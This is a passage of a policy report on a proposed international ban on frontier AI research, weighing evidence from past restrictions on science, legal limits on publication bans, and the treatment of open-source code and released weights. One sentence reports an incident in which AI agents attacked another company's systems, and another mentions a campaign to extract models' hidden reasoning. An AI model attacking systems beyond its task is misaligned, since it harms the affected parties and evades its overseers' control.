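The controls may not have failed by the government's own standard, since delay was useful to the NSA. Inman recalled that foreigners adopted encryption more slowly than he had feared. He attributed this to a lack of demand, though the weak encryption in exported products may have contributed.

Inman later changed his mind about the research itself. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect private information. The NSA had treated the research mainly as a threat and underestimated its value for defence. Officials who restrict machine-learning research could make the same error with methods for detecting cyberattacks. Researchers who want to publish are not neutral judges of the danger either. Hellman admitted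 with regret that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego instead of asking what was right.

Cryptography differs from machine learning most in the hardware it needs. Anyone who obtained good encryption software could run it on an ordinary computer, so the government had no scarce equipment to control comparable to the AI chips that Scher and colleagues want to monitor. The history of cryptography is therefore poor evidence that limits on chips would fail. It is more relevant to limits on papers, code and finished models, which people can copy as easily as encryption software.

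## Measured effects of restricting research in other fields

The histories of nuclear physics and cryptography describe how governments restricted research, but not how much research was lost, because nobody knows what scientists would have done otherwise. Economists estimate such losses by comparing restricted researchers with similar researchers who were not restricted, before and after the restriction began. If the gap between the two groups widens, they attribute the change to the restriction. The estimate will be wrong if something else changed for only one of the groups, as often happens in wars and political crises.

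### Secret patents and missing journals

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 patent applications. Like the order George Davida received decades later, these orders carried a threat of prison. Officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this episode to measure how secrecy affected the companies involved and later inventors.

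He compared patent owners mainly by the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. His main sample covered 727 pairings of an owner with an area of technology. Every owner had patented in that area before the war and had received at least one secrecy order. After adjusting for how often each had patented in the early 1930s, owners whose applications had all been made secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that area in 1946–1950 than owners with almost no secret applications. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points in the first period and 40 points in the second. Companies that did research for the government during the war showed no clear change, perhaps because they still had a customer for their inventions.

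The main weakness is that patents measure invention imperfectly. Some owners may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks many did change their research, because small companies reacted most and large ones are usually better placed to switch to trade secrets.

Secrecy also appears to have delayed other inventors' work, though it did not permanently deprive them of the ideas. Secrecy orders on applications filed in 1940 could last five years, while officials lifted most of those on 1945 applications within months. Among owners without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjustment for ordinary differences between the years. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded.

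The effect on products was similar. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant.

Supporters of an AI prohibition can also draw on this study. New technical words from secret patents hardly spread into books until the secrecy orders ended in 1945, which suggests that the orders kept information from spreading. The fields with the most orders, such as radar and synthetic rubber, grew quickly before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small. Gross could not determine whether it was, because he had no comparable fields without secrecy.

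The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries but left them free to continue their own. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, conferences collapsed, and Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had relied on the best research from enemy countries with fields that had relied on research from home.

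American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany. Before the First World War, 32% of their citations to leading research went to enemy countries, compared with 6% for American biologists. The results imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in top journals, relative to the biologists. The 95% confidence interval is wide, corresponding to a fall of between about 9% and 57%. Scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930.

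The war could have harmed these scientists in other ways, for instance by taking away their students. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for war deaths, excluded chemists (many of whom worked on weapons), and allowed for good and bad years in each field within each alliance. These checks make lost access the most likely explanation, although no records show how the war disrupted individual laboratories.

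This case most closely resembles the position of a biologist or meteorologist under an AI prohibition, who could continue to work but might no longer receive new methods from general AI research. The loss could be greater than in 1914, because German biochemists kept making discoveries that Americans could read about later, whereas prohibited AI methods would not exist. It could also be smaller, because AI is only one of many tools in most sciences.

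### Limits on money and materials

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. They could use private or state money to study new lines, but anyone who also had a federal grant needed a separate laboratory for that work.

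*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below its expected level after the US restricted federal funding for it in 2001. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and American researchers largely recovered between 2004 and 2007. The study counted later papers that cited 16 important early publications on these cells and compared American papers with foreign ones. It also used 51 publications on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, to estimate what would have happened without the restriction.

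Scientists at leading universities and those with foreign partners drove the recovery. Several universities had raised large private donations, and private funding seems to have roughly matched federal funding. State governments also promised money, but none paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, so state grants cannot have started the recovery.

The study measures America's position relative to other countries, not the amount of research lost. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for stem-cell research in the same period, which would have widened the gap even if American output had not changed. Some American scientists also switched to animal or adult stem cells, which the study would count as a loss to embryonic stem-cell research even though it was not necessarily a loss to medicine.

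It is debatable whether the policy was a restriction, because it released the first federal grants for this research. Furman and colleagues measured its effect against the more generous terms that scientists had expected under the previous administration. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the limit had increased stem-cell funding by prompting states, companies and donors to contribute. They did contribute, but their money might otherwise have gone to other medical research, and unrestricted federal funding might have produced a larger total.

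Rules on dangerous pathogens had a different effect. A 1996 law regulated transfers of listed agents, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress also restricted who could handle these agents and strengthened oversight of laboratories. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, but this growth alone doesn't show that the rules did no harm.

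But the cost per paper also rose. The table uses figures from the study, as reported in *Pathogen Security*. The last column divides each increase by the increase for a microbe the rules did not cover.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to the unregulated microbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
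| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Unregulated microbe | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA Patriot Act and the Bioterrorism*, a summary of the study, describes a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research. The comparison with the unregulated microbe suggests that some of this increase would have happened anyway. Even the smaller increases probably overstate the rules' effect, because the government also spent heavily on biodefence after the attacks. New laboratories take years to produce papers, and money spent on secure buildings produces none directly.

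The pathogen study is most relevant to work that the MIRI draft would monitor but still allow. A medical laboratory with a larger budget might publish as many papers as before while spending much of the extra money on compliance. Measuring the burden would require recording the laboratory's compliance costs as well as counting its papers.

Official suspicion may reduce scientific output even without a formal ban. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists over undisclosed foreign ties, many of them to China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang, 2024) used a sample of over 100,000 American life scientists to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially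 when influential papers were given more weight. The pandemic complicates the comparison because it disrupted travel to China for longer than travel to most other countries.

### A global drug treaty and a seven-month pause

Psychedelic drugs are research materials under a long-running global restriction. A 1971 United Nations treaty, which nearly every country has joined, requires governments to ban drugs such as LSD for almost all purposes, but allows authorised scientists to study them.

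Nutt, King and Nichols (2013), in *Effects of Schedule I Drug Laws on Neuroscience Research and Treatment Innovation*, argue that this carve-out has not worked well. Researchers need special licences and secure storage, and few companies make the drugs to the standard required for trials on patients. The article is an expert argument without a comparison group. Research on psychedelics also declined because of public scandal and because governments tightened the rules for all drug trials in the 1960s. Trials of psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, resumed on a small scale around 2000, although the drug remained in the strictest legal category. The controls therefore made research difficult but not impossible, and it is unknown how much of the long gap they caused.

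The best-known example of a restriction that did little harm is a pause in genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concerns included bacteria that carried genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions based on each experiment's risk. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

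Biotechnology then advanced quickly. By 1978 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it as a medicine four years later. The insulin might have arrived sooner without any restrictions, so these dates do not measure their effect either. But a seven-month delay to a few kinds of experiment could hardly have changed the field much.

The guidelines that followed were more inconvenient, but scientists could get around them by working abroad or changing their method. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it had no access at home to the level of containment that the American rules required, but the attempt failed. The rival team, which worked with the new company Genentech, avoided the requirement by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells.

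### What an AI prohibition would share with these cases

| Case | Kind of restriction | Duration | Breadth | Could the work move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime patents | Criminal ban on disclosure | Up to five years for most | Individual inventions in many fields | No, without official permission |
| First World War | Lost access to journals and colleagues | About 12 years | Most sciences | Yes, to neutral countries |
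| Stem cells | Funding limit | Over seven years | New cell lines | Yes |
| Pathogens | Licensing, with criminal penalties | Still in force | Listed organisms and toxins | Yes, to countries with looser rules |
| Psychedelics | Criminal ban with licensed research | Over 50 years | Listed drugs | Hardly, because of the treaty |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Voluntary delay | Seven months | A few kinds of experiment | Little reason to, since scientists elsewhere also paused |
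| MIRI draft | Criminal ban on some research, monitoring of other work | Possibly decades | General AI methods and AI chips | Only to countries outside the agreement |

The recovery in stem-cell research depended on private money and foreign laboratories. Under the MIRI draft, prohibited research would be illegal no matter who paid for it, and most researchers could not avoid the ban by moving abroad. The early shortfall of 35 to 40% is therefore more relevant than the recovery, at least for research that the draft restricts. Scientists who lost one method could still switch to another, as some did by turning to adult stem cells.

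A halt of a few months with a fixed end date would be more like the pause before Asilomar. Supporters can reasonably cite that pause as evidence that a short, narrow halt does little lasting damage, but they cannot use it to defend restrictions that last for decades. Wartime patent owners stayed away from affected fields for at least 15 years after most of the orders ended, possibly because they had already moved their staff and equipment to other work.

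The psychedelics treaty is the only case that combines criminal law, global reach and a duration of decades. As in some other cases, its effects have not been reliably measured, largely because there was no comparable country where research continued freely. The effects of an AI prohibition would be hard to measure for the same reason.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Small patent owners and less prestigious universities suffered most when researchers had to find new customers or funding. When scientists instead lost access to ideas, Iaria and colleagues found that the output of the more productive half fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the other half. An AI prohibition could harm both groups, by imposing compliance costs that small laboratories struggle to pay and by depriving leading scientists of methods they would have been the first to use.

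### Why no single percentage carries over

The 33% fall among biochemists and the 35 to 40% shortfall in stem-cell research do not show that an AI prohibition would reduce scientific output by about a third. The first figure compares papers per scientist in one field with those in another, and the second compares American research with foreign research. If every country had restricted stem-cell funding in the same way, the comparison between America and the rest of the world might have shown no effect, even though more research would have been lost.

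None of the studies separates intended from unintended losses. Under an AI prohibition, only a decline in permitted work would be collateral, for example if protein research declined because it could no longer use a forbidden method.

Researchers may also have chosen these cases because the restrictions were dramatic. They are less likely to study a rule that changed little, and findings of no effect are harder to publish. The published figures may therefore exaggerate the harm of an average restriction. On the other hand, none of them include people who stayed out of a field because of its rules.

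The method used for the First World War could be adapted to AI even if the ban applied everywhere. Economists could rank the sciences by how often their papers cited recent machine-learning research before the ban, then check whether the most dependent fields fell behind the others. Trišović and colleagues have counted how often scientists in different fields use large pretrained models, which would help with the ranking. This method would probably underestimate the ban's effect, because nearly every science now uses some machine learning and no field would be unaffected.

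## Banning the publication of machine-learning methods

The MIRI draft would require governments to stop people from helping with prohibited research as well as from doing it. The article on research lists eight ways of helping: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that nobody could escape the ban by splitting a project between countries. Their example is a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. But the list would also apply to lecturers, journal editors and conference organisers.

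### What counts as helping

| Act | Someone it could affect | What the draft leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Funding or procuring | A charity that pays for a doctoral project | Whether it must stop paying if officials later prohibit the topic |
| Hosting | A university that houses another group's chips | Whether the word also covers visiting researchers and websites |
| Supervising | A professor whose student finds a faster training method | Whether the professor may advise the student on reporting it |
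| Teaching | A lecturer on language models | Whether methods published before the ban count |
| Publishing | A journal, or the author of a blog post | Whether a private email counts |
| Providing controlled tools or chips | A company that rents out GPUs | Which tools are "controlled" |
| Facilitating collaboration | A conference organiser | How much organisers must know about participants' work |

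The most important uncertainty is whether the teaching ban covers older methods. Companies could keep running existing models and train small new ones, so they would need staff who understand transformers. A court would therefore probably apply the ban only to new methods, but the text does not include that limit. The drafters could settle this by exempting everything published before a fixed date.

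These bans apply only to prohibited research, so authors could still publish and teach controlled research.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques should be illegal. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking privately, and that some might form an underground network. They guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

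If that guess applied to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, about 70 would remain, compared with the eight who wrote the transformer paper. Scher is less optimistic and guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Neither guess is based on data.

### Why a published method might be dangerous

The case for banning publication is that anyone can use a published method, including people who could never have invented it, and nobody can withdraw it later. A better method also lets people do more with chips that inspectors do not monitor.

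Anyone can read a paper, but few people can apply it on a large scale. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory and estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a very large computing budget. However, readers learn from a paper which idea works, which saves them from testing many that fail. Even a company that announces a result without explaining it gives its rivals some of this benefit.

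Publication cannot be undone. That is a good reason to think carefully before publishing, but it does not show that a particular method is harmful.

A newly published method could greatly weaken the hardware limits. If it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer did, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could match a present-day run of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days instead of two years. But this matters only if someone with unmonitored chips is willing to break the law, since law-abiding laboratories would need approval to use the method in a large run. The security benefit of banning publication therefore depends on how much the ban would slow people who ignore the other rules.

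### Rediscovery and leaks

People who cannot read about a method may discover it themselves. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, invented essentially the RSA encryption method. The agency kept it secret, but Rivest and his colleagues at MIT found it independently four years later. Rediscovery would normally be quick in machine learning, because the field has far more researchers than cryptography had then and about half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than 8 H100s.

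A ban would slow the rediscovery of methods by reducing the number of people looking for them. If Scher's guess were right and rediscovery took proportionally longer as research effort fell, a method that would now take six months to rediscover would take between 5 and 50 years. The assumption of proportionality is crude, because a few talented people may make most of the important discoveries, and AI systems running in secret could replace some of the missing researchers. But the calculation shows why past rates of rediscovery are a poor guide to what would happen under a ban that most people obeyed.

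Leaks are harder to prevent. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, so an employee can remember one and repeat it to a new employer. Outsiders can also learn from a model without seeing any paper. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI attributed partly to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Once a method leaks, people who break the law can use it, but a publication ban still forbids everyone else to discuss how to detect it.

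### What American law would allow

American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published, than of other limits on speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a newspaper, though it suggested that the government could block publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A catastrophe from AI might be irreparable, but a paper on faster training would rarely cause one directly or immediately, because other people would first have to build something with it. The judge in the Progressive case accepted weaker evidence, but no higher court reviewed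 his reasoning.

A government could avoid prior restraint by prosecuting authors after they published. But a law against papers on efficient training would still be content-based, since officials would have to read a paper to know whether the law applied to it. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), courts uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether the ban was necessary. If limits on chips worked well, a court could treat them as a less restrictive alternative. The government would then have to argue that hardware controls would fail without the ban on papers.

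In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law. It stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups. By that reasoning, Congress could probably forbid an engineer from coaching a secret AI project, but it would find a public lecture much harder to ban. Another federal law makes it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. The MIRI draft has no similar intent requirement.

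A treaty would not remove these obstacles, because the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. The government has more freedom to restrict publication when people have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A government could ask for similar promises from people it gave access to secret methods, but these would not bind an academic who discovered a method independently. Restricting software would also raise the question, litigated in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, of how far free-speech law protects code.

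### NSDD-189 and the export exemption

American policy has favoured open publication since the Cold War. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines *fundamental research* as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and states that its products should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, the government should classify federally funded research at universities and laboratories if national security requires control over it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before they award a grant.

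The directive followed a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. Supporters of an AI prohibition could reply that Soviet engineers also needed equipment to use what they read, whereas anyone with a few chips can try a new training method.

NSDD-189 would be a weak defence against a ban. It covers only federally funded research, a president can replace it, and it allows any restriction that a statute imposes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

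A separate exemption in the export rules has more practical effect. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, export controls do not apply to technology or software from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A university that accepts limits on publication can lose the exemption. As Oklahoma State University explains to its researchers, the rules on military technology have a similar condition.

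A ban could therefore also restrict what researchers discuss within a laboratory. If the United States required officials to review machine-learning papers before publication, a laboratory might lose its export exemption while it waited. It could then need a licence to explain the technology to a foreign doctoral student, if that technology was on the control list. The exemption would return once the restrictions ended. The existing rule already has a provision for government-funded research under security controls, which qualifies once researchers have met the controls and are free to publish. Lawmakers could extend that provision to privately funded work, but this would not remove the licence requirement during the wait.

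The exemption is already under pressure. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes a pending bill that would deny federal funding for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support national defence. Another proposal, which Congress did not adopt, would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left. Unlike these measures, which restrict whom scientists work with, a publication ban would limit what they may share with anyone.

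### European human-rights law

European law gives governments more freedom to restrict publication. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that have a clear legal basis, serve an aim such as public safety, and are necessary in a democratic society. The article does not forbid prior restraint, though the European Court of Human Rights examines such orders very carefully.

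*Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) concerned newspaper reports on the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The court accepted temporary orders against the reports while the material remained confidential, but found that Britain violated Article 10 by keeping the orders in force after the book came out in the United States. A European government might therefore be able to suppress a new training method for a time, but probably not after it had leaked.

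### How open the field is in 2026

Many leading companies already keep their methods secret. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports on a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of all 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. The researchers found 2,077 papers whose first or corresponding author worked for one of these companies, but over half of the companies had none. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. In 2025 these companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers.

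The study probably overstates the companies' secrecy, because it did not count blog posts or technical reports. It also left out Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. But Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports a similar finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that developers of the most advanced models now disclose little about how they train them.

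Google DeepMind has become more cautious about publishing too. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened its vetting of papers. The company imposes a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher who cannot imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

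Chinese companies often publish more. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot have all issued long technical reports on their models, and DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed account of R1's training in Nature in 2025. University researchers still depend on papers for jobs and grants, and submitted more than 20,000 to the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A publication ban would therefore most affect academics and companies that share their work. It would have little effect on the most secretive companies, although the ban on the research itself would still affect them.

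There is little evidence that withholding methods slows rivals for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. OpenAI's secrecy may still have delayed DeepSeek, since nobody knows how quickly it would have caught up if it had had full instructions. Rivals also learned from o1's release that the approach worked. A government that banned both the research and the release of such models might delay rivals for longer.

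### Who would lose from a ban

Doctoral students would be among the first to suffer. Their theses are normally public, and employers judge them by their papers. A student whose topic became prohibited in the third year would have no thesis or papers from the work, and a supervisor who continued to help could break the law. Senior researchers could change subjects more easily.

Journal editors usually send a manuscript to several reviewers before anyone has judged its importance. If the manuscript contained a prohibited method, the editor would already have shared that method with the reviewers, who could not discuss it. The draft has a provision for reporting inadvertent discoveries but no instructions for a reviewer who receives one. Reviewers also could not check whether an idea was new if earlier work on it was secret.

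Researchers who test other people's claims would lose access to the details they need. Companies already have commercial reasons to hide unflattering results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. A publication ban would also give companies a legal excuse. A study showing that a supposedly efficient method does not work might be lawful in principle, but explaining the experiment without describing the method would be hard.

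Disputes over outside safety evaluators show that secrecy can hinder audits even without a ban. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. *Контроль вместо безопасности* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports, although it lets them choose their methods and conclusions. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents attacked another company's systems, but the researchers said their main conclusions survived. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluation.

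Outsiders need access to information about how AI models are trained to judge warnings from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is growing dangerously fast. If the law barred evaluators from describing how developers trained those models, the public would find it harder to tell whether the fears were justified.

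The loss to safety research could prolong the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, had a years-long record of success and researchers agreed on which methods worked. Scientists normally reach such agreement by publishing results and trying to refute each other, but the ban could prevent this for any safety technique that also made models more capable. Exempting all safety papers would be risky, however, because some help developers build stronger models.

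### Delay, review and restricted circulation

A government could delay publication instead of forbidding it. A six-month delay would let officials prepare for a more efficient method, for example by lowering the number of chips people may keep without supervision. But Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Six months might not be enough to find them all, and a delay of several years would harm a doctoral student almost as much as a ban.

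Scher proposes that organisations and researchers doing high-risk work submit their results for review before publication, with software helping to check them. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers handled only dozens. Spending one working day on each of the 20,000 NeurIPS submissions would occupy about 90 reviewers for a year. Software could reduce that work, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers, about 200 papers would be delayed until a person corrected the mistake. Many programmers also update public code every day, and Scher accepts that this practice would have to change in high-risk fields. American courts would probably insist on short deadlines and prompt appeals.

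Restricted circulation means publishing a summary and giving the details only to approved readers. Biologists nearly tried this in late 2011, when a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out key methods from studies of how bird flu could spread between mammals. Officials struggled to find a lawful and practical way to share the details with selected scientists. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both. The Dutch government made one of the teams obtain an export licence before publication.

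For AI, a system of approved readers could protect some auditing and safety research, because vetted specialists could still check a method. But it would favour people at well-known institutions in countries the reviewers trusted. It would also become less secure as more people gained access, but a very small group might miss errors that a wider audience would catch.

These measures would do less damage if they applied only to papers that meet a measurable test. A law could require authors to submit a paper to officials before publication if their own experiments showed that a general training method cut computation by more than a stated factor, such as three. The authors could publish after 30 days unless officials had asked a court for a longer delay. This would exempt nearly all theory, teaching and replication, but it would miss a method whose value became clear only when someone else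 tried it at a larger scale.

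## Open-source software and released model weights

Open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share. In AI, people use the term for three things: general programming libraries, the code and instructions for training a particular model, and the model's *weights* (its parameters). Many models called open-source are only *open-weight*. Anyone can download and run them, but the developer may keep the training data private or restrict some uses in the licence.

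| What people share | Example | Published before the ban | Published after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General library | PyTorch | Probably free to use and share | Risky if an update greatly improves training |
| Training code and instructions | A script that trains a small language model | Probably free to use within the training limits | Illegal if it contains a prohibited method |
| Weights | DeepSeek-R1 | Free to run, with limits on further training | No new models above 10^24 FLOP |

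The table describes the MIRI draft and assumes that its bans on teaching and publishing would apply only to new methods.

### Whether a library is a controlled tool

PyTorch is a free library that began at Meta and now belongs to a non-profit foundation. A programmer describes a model, and PyTorch calculates how to adjust each parameter during training. Weather forecasters and hospitals use the same functions that AI companies use.

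The draft forbids "providing controlled tools or chips" to prohibited research, but Scher and colleagues' list of definitions does not include controlled tools. The phrase could mean tools on a list that officials would write later, or any tool produced by controlled research. Maintaining PyTorch in its present form would probably be lawful under either reading, because so much permitted work depends on it.

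Updates to open-source libraries are a bigger risk than the existing code. PyTorch already includes optimisers, fast attention routines and ways to split training across many machines. If a volunteer submitted an optimiser that could train language models with a tenth of the computation, and a maintainer accepted it, everyone who updated the library would get the method. A better way to train over slow connections would raise the same problem, because distributed training is a restricted category.

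A company that sells chips can ask who the buyer is, but the maintainer of a public software library doesn't know who downloads it. National laws could punish only people who knowingly supply a prohibited project, and exempt general-purpose libraries. The exemption could not cover every new function, because otherwise developers would put prohibited methods into exempt libraries.

Library updates would also complicate approved training runs, because they can change how an approved technique works. Laboratories would probably keep using the version that inspectors had checked, even if it lacked later security fixes.

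### Training code and small experiments

Training code is more useful than weights to someone who wants to build a new model, because good code and instructions show how to train one. Weights let people run or adapt an existing model.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how hard it would be to restrict such code. In 2024 the starting program took about 45 minutes on eight H100s to reach a set level of performance. By mid-2025 volunteers had cut this to under three minutes, publishing their code along the way. Even the original run used at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/470 of the approval threshold, and half the amount of hardware that the draft allows without monitoring.

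The contest would therefore comply with every computing limit, but it might still break the rules on research. Much of the improvement was specific to small models, but the contest also helped to popularise the Muon optimiser. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. A ban that allowed such contests would leave a source of progress in place. To stop them, officials would have to monitor small public projects that are mostly harmless.

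Removing prohibited code would also be difficult. Most programmers use a system called Git, in which an ordinary copy of a project contains its full history. If a website deleted the code, anyone who had already copied the project could publish the code again.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Weights are files of numbers, and a copy works as well as the original. Barnett estimates that the top open models are about 1 terabyte each, small enough to fit on a portable drive. A website that hosts models can stop new downloads but cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

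In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate.

Governments also have no reliable way to confirm that someone has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem even for unreleased models, because training normally creates many copies on different chips. If a developer shared weights with only a few people, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not be sure they had succeeded.

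The hardware limits would not stop people from running these models, because the 1,280 GB of memory that the draft leaves unmonitored can hold a 1-terabyte model. Scher and colleagues accept this for 2025 models. But Barnett expects that governments would have to monitor even small clusters if a developer released a model that could automate AI research. The draft's lenient treatment of open weights therefore depends on the ban starting before anyone releases such a model.

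Drafters would also have to decide how to treat models that companies trained before the ban but kept private. The draft's training limits would not stop a company from publishing one later, because publishing involves no training.

### How much further training the draft allows

The draft's post-training limits are easier to judge in tokens than in FLOP. Of the usual six operations per parameter for each token, two run the model and four work out how to correct it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the limits are:

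- **Approval:** 10^22 ÷ (4.2 × 10^11) ≈ 24 billion tokens
- **Ban:** 10^23 ÷ (4.2 × 10^11) ≈ 240 billion tokens

Twenty-four billion tokens is roughly the text of 180,000 books. Most ordinary *fine-tuning* (adapting a model with a small set of examples) uses far less.

| Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop uses 50,000 customer chats, three times each | 150 million | 6.3 × 10^19 | Free |
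| A hospital uses a million patient notes | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | Free |
| A laboratory uses 800,000 worked solutions, twice each | 8 billion | 3.4 × 10^21 | Free |
| A university adapts the model to Japanese | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | Approval |
| A company specialises the model in programming | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | Ban |

The chats and notes average 1,000 tokens each, and the worked solutions 5,000. The last row matches Code Llama 70B, which Meta made by training an existing model on a trillion tokens, mostly code. The third row resembles what DeepSeek did in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to teach smaller open models to reason. That training greatly improved the smaller models, so the draft allows more than minor adjustments.

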